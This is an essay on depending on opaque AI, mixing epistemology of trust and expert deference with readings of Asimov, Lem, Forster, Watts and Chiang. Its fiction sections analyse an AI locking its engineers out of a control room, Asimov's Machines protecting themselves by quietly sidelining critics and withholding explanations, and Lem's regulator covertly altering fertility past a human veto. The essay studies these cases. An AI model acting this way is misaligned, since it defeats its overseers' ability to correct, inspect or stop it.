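# Relying on an AI whose reasons people cannot understand

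## What does it mean to depend on a system whose reasons you cannot follow?

An AI system is opaque when people can see what goes into it and what comes out but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Most AI in wide use today is opaque, often even to the engineers who built it. Doctors, judges, soldiers, programmers and mathematicians now act on the output of such systems, and a growing literature in philosophy and computer science asks when they are right to do so. Part of this question is older than AI, since patients have always relied on doctors for things they could not check themselves. But a doctor who uses an opaque system may be unable to check its output either, and there may be nobody else who knows the reasons behind it.

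In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old man has spent six days in hospital with pneumonia. His fever has gone, he breathes well without extra oxygen, and he wants to go home. The ward doctor agrees and opens the discharge form, where the hospital's prediction system advises against discharge and rates him at high risk of returning within thirty days. It gives no reasons. The doctor rereads the chart, examines him again and finds nothing to explain the warning. However, the hospital had tested the system for two years before showing its advice to doctors, and it predicted which patients would return more accurately than the doctors did.

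The case is realistic. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes NYUTron, a language model that reads a New York hospital group's discharge notes and predicts which patients will return within thirty days. The model and six physicians read the same 20 discharge summaries, 11 of them from patients who had come back. The median physician caught half of those patients and the model caught nine of the 11, with the same rate of false alarms. The test was very small, and its cases came from the same period as the notes the model had learned from. The model's predictions were somewhat worse on notes from a later period.

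NYUTron also shows where the opacity comes from. Its predictions come from training, not from rules that someone at the hospital wrote about pneumonia. The team took a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic governed by adjustable numbers called weights, and had it guess words blanked out of 7.25 million clinical notes. The training procedure repeatedly adjusted the weights to improve the guesses. The team then trained the network again on notes labelled by whether the patient was readmitted. Whatever it learned about readmission is stored in its 109 million weights, and neither a cardiologist nor an engineer can interpret a single weight on its own. Today's general-purpose models have billions of weights. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), their makers design the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge. In Quanta Magazine's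 *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, made the same point with a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around with no idea how it works.

Looking inside the network helps only to a limited extent. OpenAI's technical paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that individual units, or neurons, become active in patterns that match no concept a person would recognise. The researchers traced one complete mechanism, in a small network that they had deliberately trained with most of its connections missing. The mechanism uses a handful of parts to close quoted text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. This is real progress, but matching quotation marks is a far simpler task than assessing pneumonia.

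### Three sources of opacity

The doctor may be unable to understand the system for any of several reasons, and the remedy depends on which applies. The company that sells it may keep its workings secret, in which case a court order or a stricter purchasing contract could reveal them. Or the workings may be understandable to anyone with the right training, which a ward doctor does not have. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) uses Jenna Burrell's term for this, "opacity as technical illiteracy". The doctor could overcome it by taking a course or asking a knowledgeable colleague. Finally, the system may be too complex for anyone to understand. Full disclosure would then give the doctor 109 million numbers, and her colleague could do little more with them than she could.

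In practice, a system can be hard to follow for several reasons at once. Wood and Rebera note that even people who could understand any given part of a large model cannot review all of it, and that developers may retrain a system within weeks, making a review out of date before anyone finishes it.

Complexity matters most here, because neither a law nor a course removes it. The standard definition of this opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a given time if X does not know, at that time, all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether the result deserves belief. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if it is "impossible, given the nature of X", for X to know all of them. Enough study can therefore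 end ordinary opacity, but essential opacity lasts as long as people have the minds they have. Humphreys was concerned with simulations that run so fast, and through so many steps, that no person or group could retrace them. Somebody had at least written the equations for those simulations, which is not the case for a trained network.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition does not specify what counts as an "epistemically relevant element". If a scientist divides a computation into a few large pieces, they can know something about each one, so the process no longer looks opaque. But if the pieces are single additions, it is hard to see why any one of them is relevant. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

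This seems the better account of trained networks. A clerk with unlimited time could confirm that the hospital's computer did every multiplication behind the advice correctly, and still have no idea what any of them had to do with the man's lungs. The account also makes opacity a matter of degree, which leaves room for research to reduce it.

### Reliance, deference, trust and lock-in

Suppose the doctor cancels the man's transport and orders another night on the ward. She is relying on the system, which means that she acts as if its output were correct, whether or not she believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* quotes the philosopher Richard Holton, who describes relying on something as planning around the supposition that it will happen. People can do that even when they have many doubts.

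A doctor defers to the system if its verdict is her reason for believing that a patient is not ready to go home. If she privately considers the advice nonsense but follows it because hospital policy requires it, she relies on the system without deferring to it. She also isn't deferring if she goes back to the bedside, hears a faint crackle in the patient's left lung and changes her mind because of it, since she now has a reason of her own.

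A person who defers to an AI is epistemically dependent on it, because her belief rests on reasons she does not have. She might be unable to assess those reasons even if she saw them, as Hardwig (1985) observed of laymen and experts in *Epistemic Dependence*. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes a doctor in this position, who drops her own medical reasoning in favor of an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case weighed most in it.

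Trust requires more than reliance, and philosophers disagree about what else it requires. Annette Baier distinguishes the two by how people react when things go wrong. Someone whose alarm clock fails is disappointed, but someone whose friend fails them may feel betrayed, because they trusted the friend and merely relied on the clock. Katherine Hawley argues that the difference is commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a colleague who reliably brings too much lunch to work and lets someone else eat the leftovers. That person relies on the colleague but has no grounds to feel let down on a day without leftovers, because the colleague never promised any.

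By either test, the doctor can rely on the prediction system but cannot trust it. She can trust the engineers who vouched for their testing and the committee that ran the two-year comparison. Some philosophers use a weaker notion of trust, which requires little more than believing that a thing is worth relying on, and a machine can be trusted in that sense. The choice of definition matters less than a problem Koskinen (2023) raises in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*. Scientists have long used instruments that they could not themselves explain. On the usual view, this was acceptable because somebody who deserved trust understood the instrument and took responsibility for it. Nobody meets all of those conditions for an essentially opaque system. The hospital's engineers may be honest and careful, and they can answer for how they tested the system, but they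 cannot vouch for how it reached its prediction for this man.

Over the years, the hospital could also face lock-in, where a practice persists because it has become too hard to abandon, whether or not it is still the best choice. Suppose the hospital comes to run every discharge through the system. It lets its most experienced ward doctors retire without replacing them, younger doctors get little practice at making the decision alone, a skill that fades without use, and the insurer starts to require the system's approval before it pays. Then the system gets worse, or a better method appears, but the hospital carries on because stopping would be too hard. No single doctor need have chosen this outcome, and each night's decisions may have seemed reasonable at the time.

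### An answer, evidence, and two kinds of why

Suppose the system is right that the man should stay in the hospital. He has a clot in a leg vein, and if he went home, it would reach his lungs within a week and he would have to return. The doctor has evidence that the system's answer is correct, from the two-year comparison. But she does not understand why it is correct, because she does not know about the clot. She also does not know why the system gave that answer.

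Understanding why a system reached a conclusion is different from having evidence that the conclusion is right. People confuse the two because a human colleague can usually provide both in one answer. If a doctor asks a colleague why he wants to keep a patient in hospital, he may point to a swollen calf, which is both his reason and evidence of a clot. With a trained network, the two can be completely separate. The patient's risk score might have risen because of a phrase that the night nurses use about patients who worry them. A complete account of the network's workings would then lead the doctor to that phrase but give her no information about a clot. An ultrasound scan of the leg would find the clot without explaining how the network produced the score.

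Evidence of correctness is separate from both. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a study of opaque methods in astronomy, describes the view that people can establish a black box's reliability without understanding its inner workings. The hospital did something like this when it compared forecasts with outcomes. The philosopher Emily Sullivan, whose argument the paper also describes, holds that the obstacle to scientific understanding is "link uncertainty", or doubt about how a model connects to what it is supposed to represent, rather than opacity itself. Similarly, Helen Meskhidze argues that cosmologists do gain understanding when they use machine learning alongside conventional simulations, because the conventional physics anchors it. If they are right, a hospital that wants to understand its patients better should put at least some of its effort into studying the patients, for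 instance by scanning the legs of people the system flags, rather than putting all of it into studying the network.

None of this settles what the doctor should do tonight. She has an answer and some general evidence for it, but neither kind of explanation.

### The dilemma

Humphreys used the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the general problem that people have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. The doctor must choose a policy, and the two obvious ones are both bad.

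If she followed the system only when she understood its advice, the hospital would lose most of what it wanted the system for, even though this approach sounds responsible. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an algorithm that outperforms physicians must sometimes conflict with their judgment, and that physicians do not know what to do with advice that conflicts with what they already believe.

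In an invented example, the doctors and the system each judge the same 1,000 discharges, yes or no. The doctors get 800 right, the system gets 850 right, and they disagree about 150. Exactly one side is right in each disagreement, so the system must be right in 100 of them and the doctors in 50. The system's advantage comes entirely from those disagreements. If the doctors follow their own view whenever they cannot see the reason for the system's advice, and they never can see it when they disagree, they will still get only 800 right.

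Following the system every time would raise her total to 850 correct judgments, but she would get 50 patients wrong whom she would have judged correctly on her own. Someone who could tell those 50 from the other 100 in advance would reach 900.

People can sometimes tell when a system is wrong. Wood and Rebera imagine a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat; a guard checks the video, sees no weapon, and takes no action. He can catch the mistake because he can see whether the person is armed. The doctor has looked twice and found nothing, but she would find nothing whether the system had made a mistake or had detected something she cannot. Lange adds that these systems lack the usual signs of a failing expert, such as hesitation and self-doubt. That is slightly overstated, since many of them attach a probability to their output, but the doctor cannot work out from "70 percent"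 whether this man is one of the 50.

Those 50 are at least plain errors, but the system might also serve an aim the doctor does not share. Suppose the vendor's contract pays it for every readmission avoided, and the vendor has set the advice to minimise readmissions alone. The forecast could then be perfectly accurate and the advice still bad for the man, because another week in hospital may harm him more than a second short stay would. A doctor who follows every line on the discharge form has no way to notice. The two-year comparison would not help her either, because the hospital counted only readmissions.

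## What has fiction worked out about such dependence?

Writers described dependence on machines that nobody understands long before such machines existed. Some did so carefully enough that readers can check what the characters know, what they could find out, and whether their conclusions follow.

### Right results from false beliefs

In Isaac Asimov's story "Reason" (1941), collected in *I, Robot* (1950), two engineers, Powell and Donovan, have assembled a robot called Cutie. Their company hopes it will run, alone, a space station that collects the Sun's energy and beams it to Earth and other planets. Cutie refuses to believe that the engineers made it. It starts from the certainty that it exists and adds the premise that no being can create another superior to itself. Because it is stronger and more efficient than a human, it concludes that its maker must be the station's energy converter,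 which it calls the Master. It decides that Earth is a comforting fiction that the Master supplied for people.

Robots loyal to Cutie bar both engineers from the control room as an electron storm approaches the beam to Earth. The men try to argue their way back in. They point to the stars in the telescope, and they build another robot while Cutie watches. Cutie replies that they only put together parts the Master had made. When they appeal to the books in the library, it says the Master wrote those for minds too weak for the truth. Cutie is still at the controls when the storm comes. A deviation of a hundredth of a millisecond of arc would burn hundreds of square miles, and the men cannot judge that by looking out of the window. Afterwards, Cutie hands them readings that show it held the beam a hundred times steadier than that. It says it merely kept the dials at equilibrium, as the Master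 wished. Donovan asks how they can trust the station to a robot that does not believe in Earth. Powell gets him to admit that Cutie can handle the station, and concludes that its beliefs therefore make no difference.

Powell is partly right. He knows what Cutie's reasons are and that they are false, yet the results are excellent, so bad reasons do not prove bad results. But this works only because the station's designers, who had true beliefs about Earth, arranged the dials so that keeping them at equilibrium keeps the beam on target. Trouble would come if Cutie's theory and the humans' called for different actions, which the storm did not test. If a passenger ship drifted into the beam, a robot that knew what the beam was for would swing it aside, while Cutie would hold the beam steady, and Cutie has already stopped taking orders.

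Powell has another argument, based on the First Law built into Asimov's robots, which forbids them to harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. He reasons that Cutie shut the men out because it could hold the beam better than they could, and so was protecting people without knowing it. For anything the storm did not test, the men's trust in Cutie depends on that law. When the relief crew arrives, Powell tells the new man that he will hardly need to bother with the controls, but does not mention the Master.

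In Peter Watts's novel *Echopraxia* (2014), people know even less than Powell does about why the thing they rely on works. The Bicameral Order is a group of monks who have altered their brains and joined them into a single mind. They drool and speak in tongues while acolytes take notes, and their results win Nobel Prizes. Daniel Brüks, an unaltered biologist, considers the official explanation rubbish but concedes that "you couldn't argue with the Nobels".

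Watts also wrote a companion piece, *An Enemy Within*, in the form of a report to the Pope by the Vatican's scientific academy in 2093. It turns Brüks's remark into a theory. The churchmen argue that scientists cannot show that their picture of the world is true. For example, a model of the heavens with several crystal spheres predicts the planets better than a model with one, but it is no more realistic. They say science displaced religion in worldly matters only because it predicted better. Now the Bicamerals predict better than science, by methods that look like faith, and nobody knows how. By the churchmen's own standard, people should believe the Bicamerals. This alarms the churchmen, who recommend a secret alliance of the Abrahamic religions.

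Their argument jumps too quickly from "scientists cannot prove their picture true" to "prediction is all they have". A physicist can also show a rival every step between the assumptions and the forecast, and the rival can work out where the forecast ought to fail. Nobody outside the Order can check the Bicamerals' forecasts this way. Such checks matter because a theory like the crystal spheres might fit the planets' past movements very well and still be useless to someone planning to send a probe through the spheres. The churchmen themselves credit science only with predictions "under known conditions".

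The monks' followers rely on them for much more than physics. Matt Hilliard, who reviewed the novel for Strange Horizons, notes that the followers must hope the monks' baffling behaviour is part of some larger plan. The monks can explain themselves only through interpreters with modified brains, and one character asks Brüks how long he would go on talking to capuchin monkeys before he found something better to do. A Nobel Prize is evidence of the monks' knowledge but not of their intentions, on which their followers' lives depend.

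Hilliard also complains that Watts never shows the Bicamerals thinking, so readers cannot judge whether the Bicamerals have made science obsolete. This is a fair objection to the novel as an argument about science, but the omission puts readers in the same position as Brüks, who can judge them only by their prizes.

### Machines whose aims people take on trust

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in the book, Asimov describes people who cannot tell whether a result is good or bad, whereas Powell could read the record of the beam and see that it was good. Four Machines, one for each region of the world, direct the economy, and war, famine and unemployment have ended. Then small things start to go wrong. A steel company produces 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, a Spanish mercury mine yields less than it should, and a food plant at Tientsin lays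 off workers.

Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, asks the Machines' manufacturer to check them. Its research director replies that no human could, because mathematicians designed an artificial brain, used it to design a more complicated one, and repeated this for ten steps. Comparing the four Machines would not help either, because each relies on the others' results. Byerley then gives a Machine the original steel figures, its own answer and what actually happened, and asks it to explain the difference. It replies that "the matter admits of no explanation."

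Experts assure Byerley that the Machines cannot miscalculate and that nobody can feed them false data, so he concludes that someone is ignoring their instructions. He finds that members of the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, were involved in one failure after another, and he plans to ban the Society.

Susan Calvin, who has spent her life studying robot behaviour, finds the flaw in this. When an executive departs from a Machine's instructions, the Machine takes that into account and slants its next answer so that disobeying will lead him to the right result. Disobedience therefore cannot explain the errors. Yet the Society's members have all done badly: one has lost his factory, another his post on the canal, and the company that ran the mercury mine is selling it. Calvin infers that the Machines arranged this. They obey the First Law, but because they work for everyone at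 once, they apply it as a rule against harming *humanity*. Economic collapse would harm humanity most, and its most likely cause is the destruction of the Machines. They are therefore protecting themselves, for humanity's sake, by easing their enemies out of positions of influence. Calvin points out that the Machine's strange reply did not deny that there was an explanation. The Machine refused to give one because people would be unhappy to learn that they no longer run their own affairs.

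The best evidence for Calvin's theory is a detail that nobody in the story follows up. Villafranca, the engineer on the canal, swore that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer had been different the first time. The regional official who mentions this assumes that Villafranca was covering up his own mistake, and cannot find the papers. If Calvin is right, we would expect complaints like this one. People could check them without understanding the Machines by keeping a copy of every answer somewhere the Machines cannot reach and comparing it with later answers. That would have shown whether Villafranca was telling the truth, though not why the answer changed.

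Without tests of that kind, Calvin's theory fits any result. In the Eastern region, waste has risen from about a thousandth of one percent of production to under a tenth of one percent. The official there blames growing complexity, but the figures would look the same if the Machine were scheming benevolently or slowly going wrong. Early on, Calvin tells Byerley that her methods are virtually useless on the Machines, because the Machines are too specialised to have a personality she could analyse. By the end she is using those methods to read their motives, and when he objects that she is guessing, she tells him that he had better rely on her guess.

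Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, since it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces it did not understand. She is partly right, because the Machines should be compared with the wars and famines that came before them, not with a wise self-government that never existed. But the Machines, unlike a drought, get their critics dismissed from their jobs. People could also gradually reduce their old helplessness by studying its causes, as they did with malaria, and in the story they have wiped out the mosquito that carries it. By Calvin's own account, the Machines deliberately withhold the explanation and will deal with anyone who tries to stop them, so people will not be able to reduce this new helplessness in the same way.

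The ending is hopeful, if it is hopeful, because of the First Law. Byerley has a machine that nobody can inspect and that does not explain its errors, while its opponents lose their jobs one by one. Without the First Law, these facts would be good evidence of a takeover. Calvin reads them as evidence of care because she is certain of the Machines' aims, which nobody in the story can check. Asimov can stipulate that the law survived ten rounds of machines designing machines, but his characters have only the manufacturer's assurance, which was about faulty circuits.

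Even if the law did survive, it changed from a rule that protected each human being into one that permits harm to some for the sake of the rest. Calvin also admits that she does not know what humanity's ultimate good is. She says it might be a return to farming, a caste society or anarchy, and that only the Machines know. People living in a caste society could not tell whether the Machines had succeeded or failed. The hospital doctor whose system served its vendor's contract had a similar but smaller problem, though she could have asked to read the contract.

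### A brake that people cannot know when to use

In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), the Polish writer Stanisław Lem considered a machine-run economy without the reassurance of Asimov's First Law. The book is a long essay on the future of technology, but it uses invented cases for much of its argument. Lem said it went unnoticed, according to Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* (2014), and no complete English translation appeared until 2013.

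Lem discusses the "black box", an automatic regulator that is opaque even to its designer. Nobody would understand such a machine. He observes that no single person in the 1960s understood every machine in use, but society as a whole did, because someone understood each one.

Lem begins with one factory, a steel mill proposed by Stafford Beer, a pioneer of applying cybernetics to industry. The mill would regulate itself like a living organism, adjusting to wages, ore supplies and demand. Lem asks whether it should be allowed to destroy its competitors. Beer had left such questions to a board of owners, but Lem argues that if the mill must consult the board on every decision, it no longer regulates itself. If it consults them only on major ones, it will still make moral decisions whenever it cuts pay or lays people off, and it cannot warn the owners about the people it is hurting because it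 cannot detect the harm. It might do its job so well that it bankrupted every rival and ruined the national economy. An obvious remedy is to put a bigger black box in charge of all the others and program it to respect labour law, fair competition and full employment.

Lem imagines that this ruling box, after some terrible crises, achieves a stable and prosperous economy, then forecasts that population growth will lower the standard of living. It also has information about a harmless chemical that would reduce the days on which a woman can conceive from more than a hundred a year to a handful. To make the plan work, the box would have to put the chemical in the drinking water secretly, because people who knew would drink from wells. Lem gives society two protections. The program requires the box to publish every change it intends to make, and a human advisory body can stop any of them, as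 it does with this plan.

The brake works here because anyone can see the harm in the proposal itself. Lem argues that few proposals will be so clear, and that in most cases the advisers will not know whether to use the brake. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 20 of every 1,000 proposals are harmful, and that the advisers, who cannot tell which, stop 100 at random. On average they will stop two harmful proposals and 98 good ones. Of the 900 that go ahead, 18 will be harmful, which is still 2 percent. Stopping some proposals at random is therefore never the best policy. If one harmful proposal does more damage than 49 good ones can make up for, the advisers should stop all 1,000 and switch the box off. If it does less, they should stop none.

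Lem writes that advisers who hold the machine back too often make the regulation an illusion and throw society into chaos, and that it is unclear whose interests they would represent anyway. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, a recent forecast written as a story, has much the same difficulty.

The box, meanwhile, looks for other ways to restore its equilibrium. It might encourage late marriage or reward small families. If that fails, it may find a less direct method. In Lem's example, a medicine that prevents tooth decay also causes a genetic mutation, which is harmless by itself. A different medicine, popular with men for preventing baldness, causes another. When the two mutated genes combine, fertility falls. The box detects only the correlation between the tooth medicine and slower population growth, not the genetic cause, and it starts spreading the medicine. It reports the correlation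 to the advisers, as its program requires. They test the medicine on animals and conclude that it does not affect fertility, because the animals were not also given the baldness medicine.

Nobody in Lem's sequence conceals anything, yet the advisers get no warning. His box reports everything it knows, unlike Calvin's Machine, which knew the explanation and would not give it. But the box follows statistical connections without any idea of what causes them, so requiring it to be honest does not help.

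The advisers should have studied people who took both medicines, but they would have had to think of it. If the population uses 1,000 medicines, there are 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million possible sets of three. Still, the correlation the box reported was a clue. The advisers could have asked for a breakdown by groups of people, which might well have led them to the baldness remedy. So the gap in the safeguard is real, but narrower than Lem suggests, at least while the box reports few enough correlations for people to pursue each one. Lem admits that the example is crude, but he cites thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, as a sign that it is not far-fetched.

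Lem suggests that in a hundred years, prosperity under a regulating machine might come with a short tail on every sixth child, or with a general decline in intelligence, because clever people make more trouble for the machine. Nobody writing its rules would think to forbid both. Lem concludes that a society should not let a machine rule it, though he would let machines handle separate economic and administrative tasks and model how societies behave.

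Elsewhere in the book, as Nautilus explains, he accepts some dependence. He argues that scientific information will outgrow what human brains can handle, and that people will have to yield some of their agency to stronger minds if they want to keep control of their future. This is hard to reconcile with his verdict on the ruling box. He wants to delegate tasks and keep the choice of aims, but in his own steel mill example, even setting wages required moral choices.

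### When nobody can mend the machine or repeat the work

Unlike Lem's advisers, who never see the harm, the people in *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) notice every fault but can do nothing about it. Humanity lives underground, each person alone in a room, and a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. Vashti, a lecturer, hears gasping sighs in her music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair. When none comes, she threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that it accepts complaints only through the committee she is complaining about. She asks that committee whether anyone else has complained, and it refuses to answer.

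In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", sighs keep interrupting the music, the bath water begins to stink, and after a while people stop minding. Then beds fail to appear all over the world, and the committee confesses that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. In the end the Machine stops and the underground cities perish.

Forster explains that the people who understood the entire Machine had died long ago. They left full directions, and their successors each mastered a portion, but the better someone knew their own work, the less they understood their neighbour's. By Lem's reasoning about ordinary machines, this should have been enough, since the knowledge still existed, spread across many people. The Mending Apparatus, the Machine's repair system, makes the collapse believable. A fault between two people's portions is part of neither person's work, and when the repair system itself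 breaks, the people who know how to use it have nothing to repair it with.

The plot also depends on nobody opening a panel out of curiosity for years, while citizens pray to the instruction manual. Forster blames comfort and a taste for second-hand ideas, but he simply assumes that everyone would succumb to them. A few stubborn engineers would have changed the ending. The order of events is more persuasive. People abolished respirators, which they needed to visit the surface, while the Machine was working well and going outside seemed pointless. The authorities waited until the light and air were failing to ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station, in France, worked.

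In Ted Chiang's "Catching crumbs from the table" (*Nature*, 2000), ordinary humans no longer understand the technology around them, though it still works. The story is a journal editorial, written 25 years after anyone last submitted original research. Science is now dominated by "metahumans", who were altered by gene therapy before birth and share their findings directly from brain to brain. The translations they provide baffle even the best ordinary scientists, who have become interpreters. They decipher metahuman papers, take metahuman devices apart to learn the principles, and study metahuman laboratories from a distance. Mathematicians do similar work when they try to learn from an AI-written proof.

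The interpreters can check some of this work. Experiments have confirmed one scholar's reading of ten-year-old metahuman papers on genetics, so people can test a result that they could never have found. Other work is harder to check. The interpreters observe a giant particle collider under the Gobi Desert with a portable neutrino detector, and its signals puzzle them. But the detector is also a metahuman invention, and nobody knows how it works, so the puzzle could lie in either device. They could try the detector on a reactor of their own, where they know what to expect, but that would only give them grounds to trust its readings of reactors.

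The editorial ends by consoling its readers that the humans who invented the technology that made metahumans possible were no smarter than they are. This is true but not much help, because people who took the first step may still be unable to follow the later ones. The mathematicians who designed the first of Asimov's brains, for example, could not audit the tenth. The editorial makes a better case for human research just before that. Metahumans have no use for a treatment that would gradually raise an ordinary person to their level, so it might never occur to them to look for one. Ordinary people therefore have to raise the questions that matter only to them, though the rest of the editorial gives reason to doubt that they could find the answers.

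Chiang's metahumans and Watts's monks are altered humans, not AIs, so it is natural to assume that they keep some human concerns. Chiang also gives his world enough abundance that nobody has to compete with the metahumans, and his human scientists lose their vocation but remain safe. The comparison with AI is therefore good for the problem of following a superior mind's reasoning, but much weaker for the problem of what that mind wants.

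### What a story can prove

Philosophers disagree about how much people can learn from speculative fiction. De Smedt and De Cruz (2015), in *The Epistemic Value of Speculative Fiction*, argue that it makes readers imagine a situation and think ahead, as philosophical thought experiments do. Fiction, they say, draws readers in further, and its emotion and seemingly irrelevant details help them judge an idea's consequences. *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* argues instead that fiction is likely to bias readers more than a thought experiment does, because a good experiment excludes stray variables and fiction is full of them.

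"The Evitable Conflict" supports both views. Villafranca's complaint, a stray detail in a comic interview, is Calvin's best evidence, but a philosopher who reduced the story to her argument would probably cut it. On the other hand, Calvin is a wise old expert, Byerley is flustered, and she gives her conclusion beside a dying fire, but none of that makes her guess more likely to be right.

Asimov may also have given readers a wrong idea of what an explanation of a machine looks like. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) argues that his stories taught people to expect a story behind a robot's behaviour, and that this expectation led to proposals to regulate AI by demanding narrative accounts of its decisions. This influence is hard to prove. But Calvin can infer a robot's motive from its written laws, and her method would not work on NYUTron, the readmission model,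 because nobody wrote such laws into it.

A single consistent story is enough to show that two things can go together. "Reason" shows that perfect performance and absurd beliefs can coexist, so Donovan cannot infer from Cutie's religion that Earth is in danger. One story can also show that a safeguard has a gap, just as one counterexample refutes a general claim in mathematics. Lem's example of the tooth medicine challenges the claim that a duty to publish and a human veto will together keep out every harmful measure. Such a proof fails if any step fails, so it matters whether the advisers could have followed up their clue.

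Stories cannot show how likely any of this is, because the author decides how things turn out. Forster could have let someone fix the Mending Apparatus, and Asimov could have let the beam slip, without making either story less coherent.

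## When is it rational to defer to an expert whose reasons you cannot follow?

Philosophers have worked out a good deal about when it makes sense to defer to human experts. Much of this also applies to AI systems, but some of it depends on things only human experts can do.

### Why thinking for yourself can be the worse choice

Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could look into some of these, but he doesn't have time in one life to look into them all, and he lacks the talent to look into others. He struggled with first-year calculus, so he may never be able to read the case for relativity, let alone judge it.

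He argues that such beliefs can be rational, because a layperson can have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons. A patient who knows that her cardiologist has studied hearts for years has good reason to believe what he tells her about her own heart, even if she would not understand his evidence. If such reasons did not count, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person would hold a smaller share of the relevant evidence.

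Hardwig thinks a patient who read up on the matter and decided for herself would make her beliefs worse, because she would be replacing her cardiologist's judgment with one based on a few days' reading. She can ask other doctors whether he is any good, but then she relies on them. She can also raise objections, but only someone with his training can tell whether they are good ones. Hardwig lets her refuse to defer if she has evidence against the cardiologist himself, for instance that he is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for a colleague. Such evidence matters more to her than to other cardiologists, who can test his arguments directly.

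Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors, which measured how readily high-energy light produces a certain kind of short-lived particle. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched millions of photographs to find the 37 events used in the result. Many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the team as a whole knows the result.

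On the physics team, though, every part of the work had someone who understood it. Hardwig says that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence, or the chain is unsound. When a patient relies on a doctor who relies on an opaque system, the chain ends with a list of weights rather than a person who has the evidence. The patient may still be rational, but she needs a different kind of reason to believe the answer, such as a record of how often the system has been right.

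### Choosing whom to believe

On Hardwig's account, laypeople have to defer to experts more or less blindly. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks novices can do better, and lists five kinds of evidence that could help them choose between two experts who disagree. He had human experts in mind, and some of these kinds of evidence work better than others when the expert is a machine.

When the novice listens to the experts' arguments, she usually can't judge their premises, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. This is some evidence that the first expert knows more. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth delivery can mislead, because people can learn it without learning the subject. The hospital's readmission system gives no arguments. A chatbot gives as many as anyone wants, but its fluency isn't evidence of knowledge because it is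 just as fluent when it is wrong.

She can also count how many other experts agree. Goldman shows that this can be worthless with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. A second expert's agreement adds weight only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. Two AI models trained on much the same data could easily fail this test, and copies of a single model agree with each other almost as automatically as the followers agree with the guru.

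Credentials record other experts' judgment of a person's expertise. A medical degree shows that examiners were satisfied with a doctor's grasp of the field's methods and basic facts. Nobody can examine an opaque network's grasp of methods, so a certificate for one mostly summarizes its test results.

Evidence of bias remains useful, although the bias to look for is usually that of the people behind the machine. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The vendor of a prediction system also has a financial interest in favourable results, so a hospital should ask who ran the tests and whether anyone left out tests with poor results.

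The last kind of evidence is the expert's track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best of the five. A novice can sometimes check it even in a subject she doesn't know, because a question that only experts can answer today may be easy for everyone later. Goldman's example is whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, which anyone there will be able to see for themselves on the day. Similarly, thirty days after sending a patient home, a hospital can find out whether he was readmitted. Goldman admits that novices often can't get hold of such records, and that jurors have no way to look up how often an expert witness has been right. A machine's record can be easier to get, since a hospital can run the machine on thousands of old cases and count how often it was right. Some philosophers, who call their view computational reliabilism, hold that this kind of evidence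 can be enough to justify belief in a computer's results.

### Should the expert's judgment replace your own?

A novice who has found a good expert still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends belief on authority against the modern assumption that a person's ultimate authority is herself. She models her view on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. In her example, a driver stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may be in a hurry or worry about a fine, but she doesn't weigh these reasons against the law. The law *preempts* them, meaning she still has them but no longer uses them. Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief should likewise replace a person's own reasons on the question.

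*Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) identifies this parallel between authority over belief and authority over action as central to her project. The parallel is imperfect. A legislature can create a duty for drivers to stop, but a doctor can't make a diagnosis true by believing it, so the doctor's authority has to come from being right more often.

Raz has an argument for deferring to an expert whose reasons you cannot follow, which Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls the track-record argument. Suppose someone knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than she does on a range of questions. She decides to give its verdict extra weight but still to make up her own mind. She is then wrong as often as the authority when she sides with it, and as often as before when she overrules it, so she would do better never to overrule it. Zagzebski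 adds an experiment in which subjects predict whether a green or a red light will flash. If green comes up 75 percent of the time, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75 percent of the time. People choose green about 75 percent of the time, and if their guesses are unrelated to which light flashes, they are right 62.5 percent of the time.

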